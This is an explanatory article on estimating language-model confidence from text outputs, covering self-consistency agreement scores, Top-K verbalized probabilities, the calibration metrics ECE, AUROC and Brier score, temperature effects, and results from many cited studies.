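# Self-Consistency and Top-K Verbalized Confidence in Language Models, and How Scores for Other Candidate Answers Bias Them

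## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be good?

A large language model is a program that answers questions by continuing text. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether to rely on it. Researchers therefore try to give each answer a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that it is correct. They call this number the model's confidence.

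Two methods estimate a model's confidence using only the text it returns. Self-consistency confidence measures how often an answer recurs when the model is asked the same question many times. Top-K verbalized confidence is the probability the model writes for an answer when asked to list its K best guesses with a probability for each. In both cases, the confidence in one candidate answer, the target answer, depends on how the model treats the other candidates. Because the same model produces and scores the candidates, a bias in that model can distort the result.

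### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

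A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides the scores by the temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time. Anyone who counts repeated answers has to account for temperature, because the same model's answers agree more at a low temperature than at a high one.

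A token's probability measures how likely that token is to follow the preceding text, which is narrower than confidence that an answer is correct. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word is likely to follow the ones before it. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a history question but different strings of tokens. They avoided this problem by offering lettered options, so that a single letter stood for each answer. With this format, the probabilities of their largest models matched well with how often the answers were correct.

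Kadavath and colleagues extended the idea to answers that the model had written itself. Their prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model puts on "True". The model judges the proposed answer with a single token, however long that answer is. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general, on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming. But unless the prompt included worked examples, P(True) tended to be close to 0.5 and was a poor estimate of how often the answers were right.

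Those results come mostly from models trained only to predict text. Commercial chatbots are trained further on human ratings, which pushes probability toward the replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly overconfident, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that such training generally worsened the match between probability and accuracy in Llama-70B, an open model from Meta.

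### Why the probabilities are often out of reach

None of this is usable with many commercial models, because the companies do not release the token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what each recent model returns. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position. GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, only in some configurations. Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro in November 2025. Anthropic has never returned them for Claude.

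The newest models also restrict these settings. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, a request must omit both the temperature and the log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning switched off, so the restriction always applies to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the temperature. Users of these models can still repeat a question as often as their budget allows, but they can no longer control how much the answers vary.

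Security is at least part of the reason. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used these outputs, and OpenAI restricted its interface after learning of it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that outsiders could also use the outputs to find a model's internal dimensions or detect an update, although it concluded that providers didn't need to change their practices.

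Even when the probabilities are available, they can be coarse. Of nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), only two exposed log-probabilities, and between 65% and 94% of the scores derived from them were above 0.99. Without log-probabilities, users have to estimate confidence from repeated answers or from the model's own statement. They can still estimate P(True), but it takes more queries. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT the true-or-false question repeatedly and used the share of "True" replies as the estimate.

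### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways, and it can have either without the other. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) calls a score discriminative if correct answers tend to get higher scores than incorrect ones. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores.

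The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The best possible ECE is zero. Studies differ in the details; Kadavath and colleagues, for instance, use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each.

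The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that always states a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

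For example, suppose a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6, and three in each group are right. With one bin for each confidence level, accuracy is 0.6 in both bins, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

For the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 confidence contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer contributes 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The ten answers' contributions add up to 2.85, an average of 0.285, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 for every answer.

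To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in six pairs, the lower score in six, and the same score in twelve. Counting each tie as half gives 12 out of 24, or 0.5. The score therefore doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, since an answer at 0.9 is exactly as likely to be right as an answer at 0.6, even though many readers would consider its ECE of 0.15 a modest error.

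Other scores for the same ten answers show how far the measures can come apart.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to five (three right) and 0.6 to five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to the six right answers, 0.2 to the four wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 |

The confidences in the second row are perfectly calibrated but don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% has an ECE of zero. The last row has the worst calibration and Brier score, but a user who accepted only the answers with a confidence of 0.3 would never accept a wrong one.

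Some faults in the table are easier to repair than others. If scores run too high or too low, the error can be measured on questions with known answers and then corrected. Tian and colleagues do this with temperature scaling, which applies the temperature operation to finished confidence scores, using the setting that best fits known outcomes. Such a correction stretches or compresses the scale but preserves the order, and tied answers stay tied, as *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* notes. It could therefore bring the scores in the last row much closer to the truth, but it could not improve the ranking in the second row.

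Xiong and colleagues found a real case of the second row in 2023, when they tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They asked the model to reason step by step and then give its answer and its confidence. GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. The ECE was therefore 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which is close to ideal. But because every answer had the same confidence, the AUROC could only be 0.5, and the stated confidence could not help identify the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

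In the same study, when the prompt asked GPT-4 for an answer and a confidence without step-by-step reasoning, the ECE on GSM8K was 0.31 and the AUROC 0.81. The reasoning prompt made the ECE nearly five times lower by raising accuracy almost to the level of the confidence, which was stuck at the top of the scale. The confidence therefore no longer usefully ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues conclude from their reasoning prompts in general that a lower ECE need not mean that a model has become better at judging its own answers. For this reason, Hsiao reports how widely the scores spread over the scale alongside the calibration error.

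Access to the internals of 2023's models would have helped only a little. Xiong and colleagues compared their text-only methods with methods that read token probabilities, and the AUROC was 0.522 for the former and 0.605 for the latter. Both are close to guessing, which scores 0.5. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model on the responses of seven language models to predict whether a response is correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven models. That is a strong result, but the method needs labeled training data, and the prediction doesn't come from the model that wrote the answer.

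### What the scores are for

How much each quality matters depends on how the confidence score is used. The simplest use is abstaining, where the system answers only when its confidence is above some threshold. For this use, it matters most that correct answers rank above wrong ones. In the ten-answer example, a system that answered only at 0.9 would decline half of the questions and be right on 60% of the rest, the same accuracy as if it had answered them all. GPT-4's confidence on GSM8K was always 100%, so any threshold would either accept all of its answers or reject them all.

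Deferring to a person is similar, except that doubtful answers go to someone who can check them. If that person has time to check only a tenth of the answers, a good ranking is again enough to pick out the least certain ones. Calibration matters when the decision to check depends on weighing the harm of an error against the effort of a check. Suppose a wrong answer is eight times as bad as having to do a check, and a check always catches the error. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in eight. If confidence is calibrated, this means checking every answer with confidence below 0.875. Applied to the ten answers, this rule would send those at 0.6 to the reviewer and leave the five at 0.9 unchecked, even though two of those five are wrong.

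Confidence can also be used to choose among answers. Xiong and colleagues, for example, gather several responses to a question, compute a confidence for each distinct answer, and return the answer with the highest confidence. This requires comparing answers to the same question, but the AUROC is usually computed over answers to many different questions. A confidence score can have a high AUROC just because it is higher on easy questions than on hard ones, even if it doesn't help pick the better of two answers to the same question.

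## How does agreement among sampled answers become a confidence score?

Self-consistency was first used to improve the accuracy of answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering. They sampled 40 outputs for each question and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it. The usual method at the time, greedy decoding, takes the most likely token at every step and so produces a single output. With Google's PaLM-540B model, replacing greedy decoding with this vote raised accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

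In one example from the self-consistency paper, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled outputs reached the right answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Voting relies on the fact that several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, which splits the remaining votes.

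If that is true, the size of the majority should also help indicate whether the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the share of outputs that agreed with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure, and later work used this share as a confidence score.

### From samples to a score

To score a target answer, one asks the model the same question M times, independently, and counts how many of the answers match the target. The self-consistency confidence is that count divided by M, so seven matches in ten samples give 0.7. The target doesn't have to be the most common answer, because Xiong and colleagues define the score for any answer to the question.

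It is easy to tell which answers match when they are numbers or option letters. Wang and colleagues used software to extract the first number after the words "The answer is". Even with these formats, stray outputs can distort the count. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, at first counted 20 distinct answers from one model on a test with only four options. Removing the responses that matched no option left exactly four distinct answers. If such responses are kept, they count as disagreement and lower the score.

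Agreement is harder to measure in free text because different wordings of the same answer split the count, just as they split the token probabilities. If a model writes "Washington" six times, "George Washington" twice and "John Adams" twice, exact matching gives "Washington" a score of 0.6 instead of 0.8. An entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, can fix this by counting two answers as the same if each follows from the other, given the question. But this rule can also separate answers that don't conflict. "Washington, in 1789" implies "Washington" but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test would treat them as different answers.

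### What the share estimates

Self-consistency confidence estimates how often the model generates the target answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the score for this reason in *Mind the Generation Process*. If a model answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight of ten samples, its self-consistency confidence in "3" is 0.8, although the answer is wrong. They conclude that self-consistency "is not a confidence estimation method" and leave it out of their comparison. They also think including it would be unfair, because it needs several runs per question and the other methods need one.

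The objection is correct about what the score measures, but the score may still be useful. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Even with perfect calibration, a fifth of the answers that score 0.8 are wrong, and "1 + 1 = 3" could be one of them. The score fails only if wrong answers are too common among those with high agreement, and finding out requires checking the answers against an answer key.

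Han and colleagues themselves use sampled frequencies to train a model to predict confidence. For each question or half-finished answer, they draw 30 samples and use the share that match the known right answer as the training target. This share equals self-consistency confidence when the answer being scored is right, but the two can differ when it is wrong. Someone using a model on new questions has no answer key, so they can only count how often the samples agree.

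There is some reason to expect answers with more agreement to be correct more often. Repeated sampling approximates the model's distribution over answers, and Xiong and colleagues point out that training fits this distribution to real data. They say the score is inaccurate when the fit is poor or there are too few samples.

The largest direct test found a weak link between agreement and correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between the majority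 answer's share of the samples and its correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For each model and prompt, the correlation was higher on AIME, where wrong samples can spread over far more answers.

### How many samples are enough?

If the model generates the target with probability p and the M samples are independent, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/M). For p = 0.7 and M = 10 it is about 0.145, so the same answer could easily score 0.6 or 0.8. Small differences between scores therefore mean little. If the model generates one answer 70% of the time and an answer to a different question 60% of the time, then with ten samples per question, the scores rank the two answers in the wrong order in about 24% of cases and tie in another 17%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many samples.

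The formula also gives an error of zero when every sample has the same answer, which can be misleading. An answer that the model generates only 74% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing in every one of ten samples.

All of this assumes that one chooses the target before sampling. Many studies instead report the share of whichever answer turns out to be the most common. This share is too high on average, because an answer that is overrepresented by luck is more likely to come out on top. Suppose a model picks at random among three answers and one draws five samples. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 equally likely sequences:

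| Size of the largest group | Number of sequences | Top share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.4 |

The most common answer's share of the samples averages 0.556, although the model generates each answer with a probability of only 0.333. A pure guess therefore looks like moderate confidence. Drawing more samples reduces this inflation slowly, and the average share is still about 0.44 with 20 samples and 0.40 with 50.

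Choosing the target beforehand, such as from a separate run, removes the problem. Counting its matches among M fresh samples then gives an expected score of 0.333 in the example. The target must not be one of the counted samples, because it would always match itself. If it were the first of the five, the expected score would rise to (1 + 4 × 0.333)/5 = 0.467.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, show how the number of samples affects confidence scores. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe in words the internal activations of another model. In their task, the other model had learned a secret word that it never writes, and the oracle had to name that word. Their confidence score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. For an oracle built on the open model Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.240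 with three samples, 0.131 with five, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with twenty. Part of this drop is probably because the top answer's share is less inflated when there are more samples. The accuracy of the most common answer also rose from 28.5% to 40.2%, which brought it closer to the confidence score. The AUROC rose only from 0.808 to 0.829, so scores from three samples ranked the answers almost as well as scores from twenty.

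### How temperature moves the score

A lower temperature raises the score of the model's most likely answer because the model generates that answer more often, and a higher temperature lowers the score. The temperature doesn't affect how likely that answer is to be right.

Torrielli and colleagues measured the effect with 20 samples per question. The results for two of their four oracles were:

| Temperature | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Qwen3.6-27B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
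|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.218 | 0.613 | 0.617 | 0.233 | 0.479 | 0.837 |
| 0.7 | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.689 | 0.230 | 0.218 | 0.863 |
| 1.0 | 0.219 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.225 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| 1.5 | 0.214 | 0.054 | 0.748 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.812 |
| 2.0 | 0.204 | 0.050 | 0.738 | 0.172 | 0.077 | 0.770 |

For Gemma, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 cut the calibration error by more than 90% and barely affected accuracy. At 0.3, the oracle repeated itself far more often than it was right, and the extra randomness lowered agreement toward the oracle's accuracy of about 22%. The Qwen oracle's calibration error was lowest at a temperature of 2, but its AUROC was highest between 0.5 and 0.7, and its accuracy had dropped noticeably by 2.

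The best temperature for calibration differed between oracles, and accuracy alone didn't predict it. Torrielli and colleagues therefore propose choosing the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy on a few questions with known answers. In their task, labeled examples for five of the twenty secret words were enough to find a near-best temperature. For models with no temperature setting, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, one can only rescale the finished scores.

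Agreement scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies sampled at different temperatures. Althoubi used a temperature of 0.6, Xiong and colleagues used 0.7, and Ding used 1.0, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing in all three.

### Resampling, paraphrasing and misleading hints

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of getting answers to vary, mainly using GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They collected five responses per question, always with step-by-step reasoning. The simplest method sent the same prompt five times, and another paraphrased the question. A third added a hint with a randomly generated wrong answer, such as "I think the answer should be ...", on the theory that a confident model will stick to its answer. The score from this third method measures how well an answer withstands suggestion, which differs from how often the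 model would give it without the hint.

The table gives the AUROC on five datasets. The top row is the baseline, a single response in which GPT-3.5 stated its own confidence.

| Method | GSM8K | Professional law | Date understanding | StrategyQA | Business ethics | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, stated confidence | 0.548 | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.598 | 0.560 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
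| Same prompt, five times | 0.927 | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.608 | 0.790 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Five paraphrases | 0.744 | 0.608 | 0.698 | 0.613 | 0.795 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Five responses with misleading hints | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.713 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

On GSM8K, resampling raised the AUROC from near chance to 0.927. The gain shows that agreement contained information about these math problems that GPT-3.5's stated confidence lacked. It doesn't show how much extra samples add to a given signal, because the baseline differs from the other rows in both the kind of signal and the number of responses.

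The gain on professional law was much smaller, from 0.522 to 0.656, and there was almost none on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. One plausible reason is that wrong answers are more likely to agree when there are only a few options, as in a multiple-choice law question, than when a slip in arithmetic can produce any number. That can't be the whole explanation, because resampling reached 0.790 on the business ethics questions, which are also multiple choice. What the model knows probably matters too, since every sample can apply the same wrong rule if the model has learned a legal rule wrongly.

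Neither alternative clearly beat plain resampling. Paraphrasing did badly on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.352 compared with 0.063 for resampling, possibly because rewording a math problem can change its meaning. Misleading hints gave the lowest average ECE but a lower average AUROC than resampling. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling because it is the simplest of the three methods and the differences were small. They also point out that five samples allow only six possible scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1), which is one reason they then weighted responses by stated confidence.

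The effect of the number of responses was tested only with misleading hints, using up to 13 responses. AUROC rose and then leveled off as the number of responses increased. The best number for calibration depended on the dataset and was about four for business ethics.

### Errors that the model repeats

Drawing more samples reduces the random error in the score, but it doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, because the score then converges to a high value.

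Wrong answers that repeat across samples are common enough to matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined trivia answers from a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model, with three extra samples for each answer. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra samples. Sonnet made eight errors and repeated two. One of the repeated errors was a wrong claim about where the ambulance originated. These counts are tiny, and three matching samples are weak evidence that a model holds a fixed belief, since an answer it generates only half the time would appear in all three samples one time in eight.

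Ding's results rest on far more samples, 50 per run. On GPQA, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had the highest agreement of the models tested, with an average majority share of 0.89, yet its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. Its agreement was 0.8 or more in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the majority was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and had lower agreement. With this many samples, majority inflation can explain little of the gap between GPT-4.1's agreement and its accuracy. The course participants wrote their own prompts, so the wording varied, yet for 28% of the questions, every participant who put the question to GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, meaning agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of samples correct.

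The participants hadn't recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison in May 2026 with known versions, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. Average agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and both models had an accuracy of 48%.

Some of the agreement comes from the position of the options rather than their content. In another test by Ding, which Althoubi summarizes, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. A model that favors an option because of its position will choose it again in every sample if the order stays the same. Anyone who uses agreement on multiple-choice questions should therefore vary the order between samples.

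Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work Althoubi also describes, drew 15 samples per question and separated out the errors where every sample had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They then tried to detect both kinds of error with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. The AUROC was 0.88 for errors where the samples varied, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for the fully repeated errors. A fully repeated error has no spread, so by this measure it looks at least as certain as any correct answer. Larger models didn't make fewer of these errors, and in some cases made more.

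Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more repetitive, using the open Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off. Comparing the same model in both modes avoids the differences in size and training that confound most comparisons between reasoning models and others. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. For example, if five wrong samples split three to two between two answers, the probability is 8/20 = 0.4, because 8 of the 20 ordered pairs match.

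With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the probability that they coincided rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of competition math problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. The models also got fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, so the wrong answers from the two modes may have come from different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had produced at least two wrong samples, and the effect appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Reasoning thus reduces the number of errors, but checking for agreement is less likely to reveal those that remain.

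Adding a second model is one possible remedy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Perspective Consistency Enhances Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, found that many of GPT-4's wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had high agreement scores. They attributed this to a "stubborn bias" in the model and combined its agreement score, weighted 0.8, with a weaker model's confidence score, weighted 0.2. This raised the AUROC on all eight datasets, for example from 0.754 to 0.834 on anatomy questions, and sharply reduced the number of wrong answers with scores above 0.9.

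A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, even though they come from different companies.

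## What happens when a model gives its K best guesses with probabilities?

Instead of sampling many answers, one can ask the model for a single answer and the probability that it is correct. The stated probabilities are usually high and close together. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues plotted the confidence that four models stated on the GSM8K math problems, and most values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The researchers suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. The stated confidence was far higher than the share of answers that were correct. Averaged over eight datasets, ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3.

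Confidence scores that cluster around a few values also rank answers poorly. If a model uses only 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, about one pair of answers in five will tie, and more if it favors some of these values. In the same tests, the average AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Tian and colleagues designed the Top-K prompt to reduce this overconfidence.

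### From a list of guesses to a score

The one-stage prompt asks for only the K best guesses and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that each is correct. With K = 3, a model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra, 0.7", "Sydney, 0.2" and "Melbourne, 0.05". Tian and colleagues take the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer and that probability as its confidence, so here the answer is Canberra with a confidence of 0.7. In the two-stage version, the model first lists its guesses without probabilities, then a second message in the same conversation asks for the probability of each.

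The target answer is always on the list when it is the model's own top guess, but it may be missing when it comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier response. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the score in this case as the probability next to the target, or 0 if the target is not among the K guesses. In the example, Perth would score 0, although the three listed probabilities leave 0.05 for all other cities. A zero therefore means only that the answer isn't on the list. All unlisted targets tie for the lowest score, and a smaller K leaves more answers off the list.

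### Why alternatives might reduce overconfidence

The idea of asking for several guesses comes from psychology. Tian and colleagues cite 1980s work by Lord, Lepper and Preston on "considering the opposite", and later experiments by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, as evidence that people become less overconfident if they consider other answers before responding. Xiong and colleagues add that listing possible answers acts as a kind of normalization, because the model has to divide the available probability among them.

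The one-stage prompt follows the psychologists' procedure only loosely. Its template puts the first guess first, then that guess's probability, then the second guess, and so on. Since the model may not reason beforehand, it states its confidence in the first guess before it has written any alternative. If that confidence is lower than it would be with K = 1, the cause must be the request for several guesses, or alternatives that the model represents internally. The two-stage prompt is closer to the psychologists' procedure because the model writes all its guesses before any probabilities.

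### The 2023 experiment

Tian and colleagues tested five chatbots on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The models answered in a few words, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. These were the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

| Prompt | SciQ: ECE | AUC | TruthfulQA: ECE | AUC | TriviaQA: ECE | AUC |
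|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, K = 1 | 0.234 | 0.744 | 0.389 | 0.545 | 0.068 | 0.879 |
| One-stage, K = 2 | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.361 | 0.485 | 0.050 | 0.894 |
| One-stage, K = 4 | 0.065 | 0.763 | 0.203 | 0.455 | 0.054 | 0.896 |
| Two-stage, K = 1 | 0.340 | 0.677 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.131 | 0.855 |
| Two-stage, K = 2 | 0.169 | 0.768 | 0.395 | 0.517 | 0.047 | 0.887 |
| Two-stage, K = 4 | 0.130 | 0.729 | 0.270 | 0.463 | 0.050 | 0.861 |

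With the one-stage prompt, asking for four guesses instead of one cut one model's expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 70% on SciQ and by nearly half on TruthfulQA. The other four models followed the same pattern. On SciQ, each increase in K lowered every model's ECE, and GPT-4's fell from 0.201 to 0.056. On TriviaQA, however, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.041. It was already close to perfectly calibrated there with one guess, so the extra guesses probably pushed its stated confidence too low.

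The two-stage prompt had a higher ECE than the one-stage prompt at every K on SciQ and TruthfulQA, so having the alternatives already written out evidently did not make the model's probabilities more accurate.

To compute the AUC in the table, one sorts the answers by confidence, accepts them one at a time from the top, and averages the accuracy of the accepted answers over all the steps. Unlike the AUROC, this AUC depends on how many answers are right as well as on their order. With ten answers, six of them right, a perfect ranking has an AUC of 0.89 and an uninformative one about 0.6, while the AUROCs would be 1 and 0.5. With only three right answers, even a perfect ranking has an AUC of 0.63. An AUC of 0.455 on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't mean that the ranking was worse than guessing. The tables don't list accuracies, so the drop from 0.545 to 0.455 could come from a worse ranking, more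 wrong answers, or both.

Even with that uncertainty, listing alternatives clearly lowered the stated numbers more than it improved the ranking. On SciQ, the AUC of gpt-3.5-turbo stayed near 0.75 while its ECE fell sharply, and Claude 2's AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.711. Tian and colleagues also rescaled the finished scores with a temperature fitted on a fifth of the questions. Rescaling alone lowered the SciQ ECE for a single guess from 0.234 to 0.084, compared with 0.051 for four guesses after the same treatment. A simple correction could therefore provide most of the advantage of four guesses, given some questions with known answers.

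Xiong and colleagues measured AUROC directly and found that ranking improved, but unevenly. On the five datasets in their resampling test, a single Top-K response from GPT-3.5 had an average AUROC of 0.652 and an average ECE of 0.178. The baseline, a single step-by-step response with one stated confidence, had averages of 0.56 and 0.25. Most of the gain in AUROC came from questions about dates and business ethics. On GSM8K, AUROC rose by less than 0.04 and ECE worsened from 0.101 to 0.196, probably because the model solved fewer problems without writing out its reasoning.

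Top-K was the best of five prompts for GPT-3.5, but not for GPT-4. For GPT-4, the most consistent improvement came from showing the model its answer in a new conversation and asking how likely it was to be correct. Agreement among five samples still ranked GPT-3.5's answers better than one Top-K response did.

### Should the probabilities add up to one?

If a question has only one right answer, at most one guess can be correct, so the probabilities of different guesses should never total more than 100%. Tian and colleagues' prompt doesn't include this limit, and models often exceed it. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) shows an example in which the probabilities of two guesses total 110%.

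Some later prompts require the probabilities to sum to exactly 1. That is correct only if the list is certain to contain the right answer, as when it includes every option of a multiple-choice question. Otherwise, the sum should equal the chance that one of the listed guesses is right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses this sum as the confidence in a set of answers.

Requiring the probabilities to total 1 can therefore push scores up or down. If a model would otherwise give two guesses 0.9 and 0.6, scaling brings them down to 0.6 and 0.4. But if a question is obscure and each of three guesses has only a 10% chance of being right, scaling raises each from 0.1 to 0.33, and the model can't indicate that the answer is probably something else.

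### Top-K on a 2026 benchmark

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Top-3 prompt, which asks for three guesses whose probabilities must sum to 1, on five models released in 2024 and 2025. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong.

Their measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, rates how useful the stated confidence is for deciding when to accept an answer. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. Accepting a correct answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining an answer scores 0. With a threshold of 0.9, accepting a wrong answer loses 9 points. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer with confidence s scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s), which is −0.32 at a confidence of 0.6, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. A higher average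 is better, and a model that always stated a confidence of 0 would score 0.

| Model | One answer, one number | Top-3 | Top-3 in two steps | One number, corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | −0.91 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.22 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| Grok-3-Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.97 | −0.25 | −0.54 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | −2.23 | 0.00 |

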